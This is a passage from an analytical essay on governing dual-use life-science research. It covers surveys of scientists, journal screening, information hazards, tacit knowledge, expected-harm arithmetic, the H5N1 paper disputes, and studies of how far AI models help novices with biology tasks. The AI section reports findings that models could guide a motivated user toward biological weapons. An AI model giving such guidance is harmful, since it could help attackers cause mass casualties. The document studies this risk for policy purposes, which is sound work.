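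The most common change, made by 156 people, was to talk less about the research. Seventy-two had decided against working with particular people, and 69 had dropped a project or experiment. Only 38 had modified a manuscript, and 24 had decided not to submit one. Counts of the papers that journals alter or reject therefore miss most of the caution these scientists reported.

Most members of the committee that ran the survey were surprised that so many people had acted. In an informal poll at a biosecurity forum in Budapest in 2008, 43 of 59 people had guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had taken such steps.

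Because the response rate was low, the 15% can't be applied to American life scientists in general. People who worry about misuse were probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The sample also looks skewed towards people who had worked with select agents. 25% of respondents said they had ever done so, whereas the committee estimated that fewer than 10% of working life scientists could legally be doing so. Part of that gap may have other causes, since the question covered work done before registration became compulsory, and some small quantities of toxin are exempt. The survey is most safely used to set a minimum. Even if nobody else who received the questionnaire had changed anything, the 260 people who had would still be 2.6% of the 10,000. So some scientists do act on these worries without being required to, but the survey can't show how common they are.

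The survey also can't show whether respondents judged the risks correctly, because nobody examined their projects. Some may have abandoned harmless work while others continued dangerous work. A few expressed suspicion of foreign scientists in their comments, which the committee found disturbing. Avoiding colleagues because of their nationality doesn't show that researchers can recognise a danger in their own work.

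Two questions came closer to testing whether researchers recognise misuse potential. The first asked whether respondents' current work had dual-use potential, which the committee defined broadly as research meant only for good that someone could misapply. The second asked whether the work included any of the seven kinds of experiment on the NSABB's list, which resembled the Fink committee's. Of the 82 people who said their work included such experiments, 30% said it was not dual-use.

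Under such a broad definition, that answer is hard to defend. The committee suggested a more charitable explanation, that the list was meant to pick out work for a first look and some of that work would turn out not to be dual-use. The 30% is also only about 25 people. Most of those who did call their work dual-use said it fell into none of the seven categories. Some of them may have noticed risks outside the list, which also doesn't cover the mathematical model of an attack on the milk supply.

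The respondents strongly preferred to keep the job of screening for themselves. In the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the committee reported how many supported each measure:

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| The lead scientist makes the first assessment | 87% |
| Scientific societies have codes of conduct for dual-use research | 82% |
| Grant applicants attest that they have considered dual use | 60% |
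| Journals have policies on dual-use research | 57% |
| Institutions review dual-use proposals before submission | 41% |
| The federal government increases its oversight | 26% |
| Publication is restricted according to dual-use potential | 21% |

These answers have the same response problem as the others, and people in most professions would probably say something similar about who should supervise them. The respondents also knew little about the arrangements they favoured. Two-thirds did not know whether any society they belonged to had a code covering dual-use research. Among those who thought one did, 85 named the AAAS, which had no code of conduct for its members.

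### Measured against their own standards

In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) judged scientists without needing experts to agree on the right answer. Early in 2022 they surveyed researchers at a prestigious American university who worked in laboratories that alter the DNA or RNA of living organisms, cells or viruses. They asked how often a typical scientist in the field should consider a risk, and how often the respondent did. To keep the survey short, they asked most people about only one of three risks: a laboratory accident, deliberate misuse of the laboratory's biological materials, or the release of information that others could use to cause harm.

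Most people fell short of the standard they had set. Among students, postdoctoral researchers and staff, four of 19 met it for accidents, four of 22 for the release of information, and only one of 24 for deliberate misuse. Professors did better on information, with four of six meeting their own standard, but only one of seven met it for deliberate misuse. The junior researchers most often answered that they had never considered misuse or the release of dangerous information in connection with their laboratory. This matters because junior researchers may be the first to see an odd result, as the doctoral student was in the hypothetical vaccine case.

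Of the respondents, 93% at least slightly agreed that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider the risks of releasing information, although agreeing required no action. Only 7% had received training on those risks and 13% on deliberate misuse, compared with 70% on laboratory accidents. Only seven people thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of these risks. Respondents also thought dangerous information would be easiest to deal with while designing a project and hardest while writing it up, which is another reason to start screening early.

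Only 127 of the 347 people contacted gave usable answers, and some comparisons between groups relied on just six or seven professors. Most respondents also worked with fairly low-risk organisms and thought their laboratories could do little or no harm. A scientist who studies a harmless bacterium may be right not to think about weapons.

Greene and colleagues reply that people with so little training may not be able to tell whether their work could be misused, especially since some dangerous information comes from work that involves no dangerous pathogen. They asked a separate group of 17 people which kinds of harm they had ever considered. Most had thought about harm to the public, but far fewer had thought about harm to crops, farm animals or physical materials. The US definition of DURC covers all of these.

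### Interviews and discussions in Europe

Scientists who know about the debate do not necessarily apply it to their own work. For *Life scientists' views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research*, Engel-Glatter and Ienca interviewed 19 scientists working in microbiology, virology or cell biology in Switzerland between October 2012 and February 2013, soon after the H5N1 papers appeared. All of them knew about the controversy, but almost none had considered deliberate misuse of their own research. They explained that their microbes were mild or did not infect people, or that they were not doing the kind of experiment in dispute.

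They may have been right, since none of their projects met the NSABB's definition of DURC. But one scientist recognised during the interview that his or her own work could be misused. That person seems to have needed only a prompt, as did the drug designers who had never considered that their models could be used to design chemical weapons. Two cases can't establish how often a prompt is enough, but they suggest that some researchers miss the potential for misuse because they never ask whether it exists.

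Engel-Glatter and Ienca also describe earlier studies in which most participants did not know about the debate. Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert held seminars, mainly at British institutions, and reported in 2005 that most researchers did not see bioweapons as a substantial threat or believe that advances in the life sciences contributed to the problem. The later Swiss interviewees may have known more because of the publicity over H5N1, or because they all worked in fields close to the dispute. The Swiss study also cites the 2009 American survey as showing that most scientists who did experiments of concern failed to see their research as dual-use, which overstates the survey's figure of 30%.

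The Swiss Academy of Sciences brought together a wider group of 46 people, only about a quarter of whom worked in virology or bacteriology. Oeschger and Jenal (2018), in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, report that scientists who handled dangerous pathogens, along with some synthetic biologists, already considered biosecurity when planning their work. Participants thought awareness was low in other fields, even among biosafety officers and institute managers. A researcher who answers "unknown" on a questionnaire may therefore consult an adviser who has not thought about misuse either. Only one of the more than 30 institutes represented reportedly had specific guidelines on responsible behaviour.

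Most of the Swiss participants doubted that a code of conduct would be useful, whereas 82% of the American respondents wanted one. The wording of the question may partly explain the difference. The Americans answered a general question about whether societies should have codes, while the Swiss saw a compilation of what existing codes required. Many of the Swiss disliked its restrictive tone, though others wanted more specific rules.

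### Journals as a second check

Journal editors could catch what authors miss, but few journals seem to have prepared for it. David Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 randomly chosen life-science journals and received 155 replies. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that 12 of the 155 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and nine (5.8%) had reviewed one in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term, and another apparently thought a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review.

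The other 245 journals did not reply. If editors with a policy were more willing to reply, the true share of journals with one was below 7.7%. A 2014 study avoided this problem by using journals' published guidelines. Flores-Coronado and colleagues report that the study covered 216 journals from Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Chile, and found no dual-use policy in any of them.

Many journals may never need a policy on dual-use research. *Environmental Health Perspectives* began checking submissions for dual-use potential in 2009 and had received no worrying papers by mid-2012. The journals most likely to receive such papers, including *Science* and those of the Nature group and the American Society for Microbiology, had policies by 2009.

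The microbiology society had by then screened more than 16,000 manuscripts, and only four had been modified before publication. Two others went unpublished because their authors, who seem to have been more cautious than the journal, would not supply full methods.

Peer reviewers rarely report security concerns to editors. In the 2009 survey, 1% of respondents had ever contacted an editor because a manuscript seemed to threaten national security, while 63% had reviewed papers and never done so. More than two-thirds did not know whether journals in their field asked reviewers to look for dual-use potential. Journals also can't catch a problem in time if the paper is already on a preprint server, a website that carries papers before peer review.

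Funders see projects earlier, but it is hard to say how often they have noticed a danger that an applicant missed. Wellcome and the two British research councils adopted their review procedures in 2005. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* points out that, despite such steps, little information became public about how anyone carried out the assessments.

### How far experts agree

A second opinion is more useful if experts tend to agree. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) tested whether they do by asking 18 experienced reviewers and 49 synthetic biology students to assess up to four real projects each from past iGEM competitions. For each project, participants read a short packet, answered questions adapted from US government guidance, rated the overall risk on a five-point scale, and said which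 of eight precautions they would recommend, from extra training to stopping the project. Between eight and 11 experts assessed each project.

The experts' risk ratings for some projects covered four of the five points on the scale, and they also disagreed substantially about what the team should do. When asked how much current synthetic biology could count as DURC, they gave answers from 3% to 100%, even though they had the government's definition in front of them.

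Greene and colleagues chose projects that seemed to deserve review but fell outside the formal US rules. People might agree more about experiments that are obviously dangerous or obviously harmless. The reviewers also worked alone, whereas American institutions use committees of at least five people, who can correct one another's misunderstandings.

A committee would reduce the disagreement but not remove it. Suppose 70% of qualified reviewers would consider a project a serious risk. A committee of five, picked at random and voting independently, would reach that view by majority about 84% of the time. Two universities using such committees to review the same project would reach opposite decisions about 27% of the time, compared with 42% if each relied on a single reviewer. Discussion might bring the members closer to agreement, but it could also let one confident person sway the rest.

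Such wide disagreement among experienced reviewers is a problem for both sides of the debate. It suggests that a researcher who misjudges a project has not necessarily overlooked something obvious, and that an outside body can't claim to be more accurate just because it is independent. A single national body could at least apply one standard to everyone, however.

Better training might not end the disagreement, because the danger of a finding depends partly on things outside the laboratory. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) argue in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* that the knowledge needed for defence is hard to separate from the knowledge needed for weapons without looking at the wider context. They therefore think policies that sort research into simple categories are unlikely to work well. This fits with reviewers disagreeing about the same packet, since they may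 be imagining different attackers.

### What the rules cover

Reviewers also need to know which projects a rule applies to. In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers met in Reno, Nevada, to discuss the US policy that was due to take effect the following May. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) analyses transcripts of 18 discussions from the meeting. Participants supported the policy's goals but complained that key terms were not clearly defined. One asked how anyone was supposed to define "directly" and "reasonably", the two words that had narrowed the NSABB's definition of DURC. Another said that people in charge of carrying out the policy "literally don't know how to apply this".

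Several participants expected institutions to interpret the same rules differently. They asked for real case studies showing what had worried the government, partly to help them explain the rules to scientists. They also saw that the problem is hard to fix, because a list of dangerous organisms is clear but people may assume that anything not on it is safe. A broader definition can cover new dangers, but each institution then has to decide which research falls under it.

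The workshop is good evidence of what confused its participants, but not of how often they would have disagreed. The organisers invited people through professional networks, and Gillum and colleagues quote participants' opinions instead of testing the participants on sample projects. The policy was also new, and agencies had not yet explained how they would apply it. President Trump's order of May 2025 stopped it before anyone could learn from using it. Some of these difficulties could return under the 2026 policy, which also relies on people to judge what is likely and how serious the harm would be.

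Institutions were already applying the earlier rules differently. In spring 2024, Gillum, Tran and colleagues surveyed biosafety professionals for *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024) and received at least partial answers from 541 of the 1,096 they contacted. When asked whether their workplace did research covered by the DURC policy, about one in eight of the US respondents who answered said they did not know. Institutions also differed in whether they looked beyond the policy's list of agents and experiments. Of respondents at institutions with one biosafety specialist, 20% said theirs did, compared with 56% at those with five or more. A researcher whose project falls outside the list is therefore less likely to get a second opinion at an institution with a small biosafety team.

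### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate screen for something rare produces mostly false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a country has 100,000 research projects, of which 100 are truly of concern. The screener could be a researcher, a committee or a government office. A screen that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 90 projects correctly and 4,995 wrongly.

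| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of concern | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not of concern | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged projects, or about one in 57, are of concern. A reviewer will find that nearly every flag is a false alarm, and may start to clear projects without much thought. Scientists may also conclude that the system is a nuisance. The screen also missed ten projects of concern, and nobody is likely to look at those again because they weren't flagged.

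A second, more careful review would help. If it also caught 90% of the dangerous projects it received and wrongly kept 5% of the others, it would leave 81 dangerous projects and about 250 harmless ones. Nearly a quarter of the projects still flagged would be dangerous, but the two stages together would miss 19 dangerous projects instead of ten. The calculation assumes that the second reviewers make different mistakes from the first. If both rely on the same misleading description of a project, the second review adds much less.

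Real screening has produced a similar pattern. In one of two studies Holtcamp describes, NIH investigators read 3,444 annual progress summaries from 2009 and flagged 2.9% as having dual-use potential. In the other, they examined 734 registrations that researchers had submitted to the NIH's biosafety committee between 2004 and 2008. They flagged 1.6%, or about 12, as possible DURC, but after a closer look decided that nobody could readily use any of that research to harm the public.

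The investigators judged every alarm in the second study to be false. The study can't show how many dangerous projects the first screening missed, because they looked closely only at the ones they had flagged. Even if all 734 projects were harmless, the wider population of projects could still include as many as four of concern in every thousand.

These numbers support a low-effort first check like the Quickscan, where a flag only leads to a conversation. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends putting standard screening questions on the forms that ethics and biosafety committees already use. Low-risk projects would get a quick review and the most worrying projects a fuller one, which could prevent what it calls "oversight fatigue". Researchers are useful at the first stage because they can often clear up a misunderstanding in minutes, although they may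 be too quick to explain away a real danger.

Screening fewer projects would also reduce false alarms. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 projects involve listed pathogens, and these include 80 of the 100 that are of concern. The same screen, applied only to those 2,000, would flag 72 dangerous projects and 96 harmless ones, so more than two in five alarms would be real. But it would miss 28 dangerous projects instead of 10, including all 20 that don't involve a listed pathogen. Unless another rule covered those 20, only the researchers themselves would be likely to notice the danger.

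## How much does a published result help someone who intends harm?

When a journal withholds a paper, it deprives an attacker only of information they couldn't find elsewhere or work out themselves. If a textbook contains the same facts, withholding the paper protects nobody and still hinders other scientists. If the paper has the one fact that nobody else has published, withholding it might matter a great deal.

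Gigi Gronvall wrote in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* that the knowledge, materials and technologies for a biological weapon are already readily accessible around the world. If so, an ordinary paper gives an attacker little help. But a few papers could still matter, because one of them might supply the last thing an attacker needs.

### Ideas, details and attention

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues the ways true information can do harm. Its definition covers information that might spread as well as information that already has, so an unpublished result in a laboratory's files can also be a hazard.

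Bostrom classified information hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb might be enough guidance for a well-prepared developer, and once a test succeeds, everyone else knows the effort is worth making. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something people could already read. Someone who wants to do harm has to search through countless options, and public discussion of the worst ones shortens the search.

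Redaction removes data from a paper but usually leaves the idea. Even without the methods, readers can still learn that something is possible, which is most useful to people with the skill to work out the rest. Beginners need the missing details more, so redaction does more to stop them than to stop skilled attackers.

Trying to suppress information can also create an attention hazard by drawing notice to it. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues report in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. Anyone who follows a public argument over whether a journal should print a paper learns which paper to read. This is one reason Lewis and colleagues want scientists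 to look for hazards before the work starts, when there is no result to argue about.

### What one more piece is worth

Most harmful projects would need several pieces of information. Lewis and colleagues compare these to the pieces of a puzzle, in which a new piece is less dangerous when many others are still missing. The hardest piece to find is the most dangerous, because it saves an attacker the most work. That piece could be a widely useful technique, or a practical skill that only people in one laboratory have, rather than the surprising result that worries journalists.

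The same finding can also help some attackers more than others. A hostile state might be able to use one that would be useless to a small terrorist group. "Anyone could work this out" is a better defence of publishing when the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated ones, because they probably know an easy discovery already or soon will. The defence is weaker when there are many unsophisticated attackers, since most of them may never make even an easy discovery on their own.

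A paper that is nearly useless to an attacker today may be useful in ten years, once a technique it relies on has become cheap. Lewis and colleagues therefore ask reviewers to consider likely trends as well as the present danger.

### Skills that papers do not carry

Some social scientists think the debate has overestimated how much published papers help. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied how people make biological weapons and other biological products, and both concluded that a lack of written information was seldom the main obstacle. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew on the American and Soviet weapons programmes to argue that a programme can gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail.

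Ben Ouagrham-Gormley develops the argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, which describes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to one person, who may not realise they are doing anything special. Some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. No one person can hold all of this knowledge, and people can pass much of it on only by working side by side for a long time.

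The main example is a Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Its staff had extensive written instructions and samples from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon, but they took five years to produce it. They first needed the designers to come and work alongside them, and then spent three more years on testing to adapt the process to local conditions. Someone with only a journal article should have more trouble than these trained staff, who had state money and the designers' instructions.

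Vogel, in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, argues that the synthetic poliovirus experiment that upset Congress in 2002 depended on a skill the team had acquired through practice. Others who lacked that skill tried to repeat the work and failed, even with the written instructions and free access to materials. Vogel also cites studies showing that new biotechnologies have typically taken about 35 years to become useful. Those studies covered commercial products, which must be safe and profitable. A weapon need not be either, so the 35-year figure may not apply.

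Official reports largely ignored this work. Marris and colleagues searched the literature on synthetic biology and biosecurity and found the term "tacit knowledge" in none of the influential reports they listed, including the Fink Report. They suspect that the omission suits both synthetic biologists, who want to show that they are making biology easier to engineer, and biosecurity specialists, who would have a smaller threat to manage if tacit knowledge were taken into account.

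If the sceptics are right, full publication usually does little harm to security, and governments should focus on other measures. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* recommends stronger export controls and inspections, which disrupt a secret programme by forcing its staff to improvise or move.

### Why the barrier might not hold

The same history shows that the barrier slows people down but doesn't always stop them, since a state with enough time and money can train its own experts. The Soviet programme was rigid and wasteful, and its staff sometimes faked results. It still produced "hundreds of tons" of anthrax bacteria, according to Lynn Eden's introduction to a 2016 discussion of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*).

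The need for tacit knowledge also doesn't stop people who already have it, as the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters did. Whatever an attacker like that still lacks is more likely to be information that a paper can convey.

Other critics say the barrier is getting lower. Marris and colleagues quote an article that called synthetic biology a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Eden asked whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusions would still hold with CRISPR, a gene-editing method that is faster and more precise than earlier ones, but left the question open. Vogel had responded to the general worry in 2013 by pointing out that larger projects in synthetic biology were requiring more people and more specialised skill. Both views can be true, because a tool that makes older experiments easy also lets experts attempt harder ones. However, an attacker may be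 content to repeat an older experiment.

In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological attacks, argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that some misuse would require only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. Sceptics draw mainly on evidence from large weapons programmes, where production and delivery were much of the difficulty, so the two sides are partly describing different threats. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would answer that having an agent in a flask is not the same as having a weapon.

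Someone could fully agree with the sceptics about how hard weapons are to make and still want to withhold a paper, because one success in a thousand attempts could kill millions of people. Anyone who makes this argument needs to give numbers, even if they are rough.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a group has results that would help vaccine developers and might help an attacker. The group wants to compare full publication with withholding the sensitive part for the next ten years. Let *a* be the chance that somebody makes a serious attempt to use such results in that time, *d* the amount by which the paper raises that person's chance of success, and *H* the number of deaths if the attempt succeeds. As in Miller and Selgelid's measure of danger, multiplying the probabilities by the harm gives the expected number of deaths from publishing, *a* × *d* × *H*. If *B* is the number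 of lives that full publication would save compared with withholding, the group should publish when

*B* > *a* × *d* × *H*.

The important term is *d*, the amount the paper adds to an attacker's chance of success. If that chance is 0.5% without the paper and 0.6% with it, *d* is 0.1 percentage points. The other 0.5% exists whether or not the group publishes. Similarly, *B* counts only the extra lives saved by full publication, which would be fewer if vaccine developers could get the details privately.

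Suppose that *a* is 1%, *d* is 0.1 percentage points, *H* is 10 million and *B* is 300. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 0.001 × 10,000,000, or 100, which is less than *B*, so the group should publish. The table shows what happens when one input changes tenfold and the others stay the same.

| | Chance of an attempt | Added chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths | Lives saved | Better choice |
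|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1% | 0.1 points | 10 million | 100 | 300 | Publish |
| An attempt is likelier | 10% | 0.1 points | 10 million | 1,000 | 300 | Withhold |
| The paper helps more | 1% | 1 point | 10 million | 1,000 | 300 | Withhold |
| The harm is greater | 1% | 0.1 points | 100 million | 1,000 | 300 | Withhold |
| The benefit is smaller | 1% | 0.1 points | 10 million | 100 | 30 | Withhold |

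A tenfold error in any of the four inputs is enough to reverse the decision, and nobody can estimate any of them to within a factor of ten. Sceptics argue, in effect, that *d* is much smaller than people assume. If *d* is 0.01 points, the expected number of deaths falls to 10, and the group should publish even if the benefit is only 30 lives.

The calculation is more useful for finding where the decision changes. With the starting figures, that happens when *d* reaches 0.3 points. The group only needs to know whether *d* is likely to be above or below that level, and a specialist might be willing to give an opinion on that.

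Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. Suppose the group thinks there is a 50% chance that its figure of 100 expected deaths is right, a 25% chance that the true figure is ten times higher and a 25% chance that it is ten times lower. The average is 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 1,000 + 0.25 × 10, or 302.5 deaths. That is just above the 300 lives saved, so the group should now withhold the result, even though its best guess is still 100.

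But benefits are uncertain too. If the same doubts apply to the estimate of 300 lives saved, the average also roughly triples, to about 900, and publishing is again the right choice. Uncertainty favours withholding only when the harm is harder to estimate than the benefit, or could be far larger. That may well be true of a contagious disease, which could keep spreading, but it is less clear for a toxin, which can't spread between people.

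If another group will publish the same result in a year, withholding it prevents only one year of extra danger and loses only one year of benefit. If danger and benefit both build up steadily, the other group's publication reduces them by about the same proportion, so the better choice stays the same. The common argument that someone else will soon publish is therefore a reason to think less is at stake, but not a reason to publish.

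With a large enough *H*, the method can make almost any paper look too dangerous to publish. If *H* were a billion deaths and the other starting figures stayed the same, a paper that raised the chance of success by only 0.01 points would be expected to cause 1,000 deaths, and nobody could check the 0.01. Because the multiplication can make a vague fear look exact, a reviewer who uses such a figure should be able to describe how the paper would lead to the harm.

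### Testing whether AI helps beginners

AI could change *d* because a chatbot can explain a paper, fill in missing steps and answer questions when something goes wrong. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, which draws on the National Academies' 2025 report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, suggests that the risks from AI might not be transformative, but AI could still erode the barrier of tacit knowledge as biotechnology becomes more automated.

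The largest public test of this in a real laboratory took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, and the other could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks meant to represent skills an attacker might need. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

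Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without, overestimating both groups' success and especially the effect of AI. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. This looks like good support for the sceptics, since watching someone work is closer to an apprenticeship than reading instructions is.

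The trial is weaker evidence of no effect than those figures suggest. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant, and they tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

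*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a study done entirely on computers, found a larger effect. Across eight sets of biology problems, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets the experts had attempted. The models often scored higher alone than with a beginner, so the beginners were not getting everything they could from the models. The study appeared in February 2026, so the models it tested are older than that.

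Together, the two studies could mean that AI is good at the parts of biology that people can write down and poor at the parts they do by hand. SecureBio and RAND tested that explanation by going back to the records of the laboratory trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked at one task that began with planning on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as completing an early planning step. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks and found that only 29 had begun their last attempt with a workable plan, so the success rate among people with such a plan may have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

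Bad advice from the models explained part of the failure, and the 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes. This matters to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that beginners can't use AI safely because they can't tell when it is wrong. The trial supports this argument for mid-2025 models, but it weakens as models make fewer mistakes. Beginners would still lack practice in the lab. The reanalysis can't show whether the people with bad plans would have succeeded with good ones or still failed at the bench.

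### What the studies leave out

None of these studies measured how much one more published paper would help an attacker, which is what a journal editor needs to know. The laboratory trial compared people with and without AI, and both groups could read the open literature online.

The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and its supplies, and had them practise separate tasks instead of a whole project. They warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate for newer models or for people who are better at using AI. The participants were beginners, mostly undergraduates, so the results are weak evidence about trained biologists. No trial can show how likely anyone is to attempt an attack.

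Even a reliable figure for the effect of AI would not settle how dangerous a model is, because that also depends on the user's chance of success without it. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, someone who started with a 0.1% chance gains 0.04 percentage points, and someone who started with a 10% chance gains four points.

Tests of what models can explain have a similar limit. For *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held long conversations with three models from 2024. They concluded that the models could already guide a motivated user, and that safety assessments give a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. The conversations show what the models could explain, but the laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that a beginner could act on it, at least with the models available then.

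AI developers run their own tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested whether its November 2026 model could predict the results of unpublished experiments, devise new computational methods and carry out laboratory work in a simulation. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) is largely about how far such measurements are from an estimate of actual risk.

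Developers can also add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The laboratory trial used models with these filters switched off, so it measured what the models could do, but not how much help an ordinary customer would have got or how well the filters work. A company's filters also don't protect against misuse of a model that people can download and run on their own computers.

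Automation might help someone who intends harm more than advice does. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a laboratory in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and operate the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, thinks such laboratories can reduce the skill their users need, but notes that people still built and stocked this one and dealt with its breakdowns. The *Nature* paper does not show that a beginner could do dangerous work there. The tacit knowledge has moved from the user to the laboratory's operator, who therefore has a chance to refuse a request. Vogel, writing after July 2025 in *AI and bio threat assessments*, accepted that AI could become a concern for weapons development but thought the possibility "remains distant".

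For an editor, AI can both lower and raise *d*. One more paper adds less if a model can already assemble the answer from scattered public sources, but it adds more if a model can help an unskilled reader use a paper that he or she couldn't have used before. AI may also weaken redaction, since a capable model might work out what the authors removed. The UK's AI Security Institute has begun testing a version of this problem. The institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that if agents can reconstruct a biological AI tool from the little its developers have published, restricting access to the original may give less protection.

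## What happened when papers were held back, cut or contested

Editors and officials have had to judge papers without a reliable estimate of how much each would help an attacker. Serious disputes have been rare. The National Academies counted only six manuscripts that the NSABB reviewed between 2005 and 2012.

### Two papers from 2005

The study of the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus was already in peer review at *Science* when people began to ask whether the journal should print it. The authors were advised to consult experts at three federal health bodies. The office of the US health secretary then raised concerns of its own, so the NSABB had to examine the paper shortly before publication. The board approved it but suggested changes to the text. *Science* was free to decline the changes, and it published the paper without them, alongside an editorial. In *Restricted Science*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley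 and Fye (2014) note that the board decided quickly and that there was little public debate.

The other disputed paper of 2005 was a mathematical model of an attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin. Its authors wanted to show how to protect the supply, but officials feared that it would guide an attacker. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had accepted the paper and sent proofs to reporters, on condition that they wait to write about it. The health department's assistant secretary for emergency preparedness then wrote to the journal, which delayed publication while its representatives met officials to hear their specific objections. The academy's governing council then decided to publish the paper unchanged.

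The academy's president, Bruce Alberts, wrote an accompanying commentary and suggested that the NSABB use the paper as a case study. According to Holtcamp, the journal argued that the public should know about the danger and that free inquiry makes people safer in the long run.

In both cases the health department objected at the last moment. Reporters already had the text of the milk paper, so refusing to publish it would have left copies in circulation and given the reporters a better story.

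Some experts have since argued that the milk paper and the mousepox paper were less useful to anyone planning misuse than they first seemed. According to the National Academies, these experts think this came to light only because readers with many kinds of expertise could examine the papers. That is a benefit of openness, but nobody could have counted on it beforehand. The same readers might have found a paper more dangerous than it looked, and by then it would have been too late to withdraw it.

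### The request to cut the H5N1 papers

The dispute over the two H5N1 papers of 2011 went on much longer. That September, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam described his results at a conference in Malta, in language that alarmed security officials. NIH had agreed to fund his project several years earlier, and his laboratory had followed Dutch and American safety rules. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one on similar work to *Nature*.

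Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the NSABB, recalled in *H5N1* that somebody had shown the papers to the White House's national security staff. The staff took their concerns to the health department, which asked the board for advice. Ehrlich (2014) wrote that the board and a working group then spent hundreds of hours on the papers in closed meetings.

In December 2011 all 23 board members voted to recommend that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair explained that the possible harm from full publication seemed to outweigh the benefits. The board did not want to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them.

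The government passed this advice to the authors and journals as a request. NIH (2011) described the recommendations as "non-binding" and announced that the government was working on a secure way to share the missing details. The journals and the researchers agreed to the cuts, but *Science* made its agreement conditional on a written, transparent plan for giving the information to all responsible scientists who asked for it as part of their work. Bruce Alberts, the editor who set that condition, had defended printing the milk paper in full six years earlier.

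In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues voluntarily paused research that could make H5N1 more transmissible. Paul Keim, the NSABB's chair, called the pause "an Asilomar moment". It gave governments time to discuss future experiments, but it could not settle what to do with two papers that were already finished.

### Nowhere to keep the missing details

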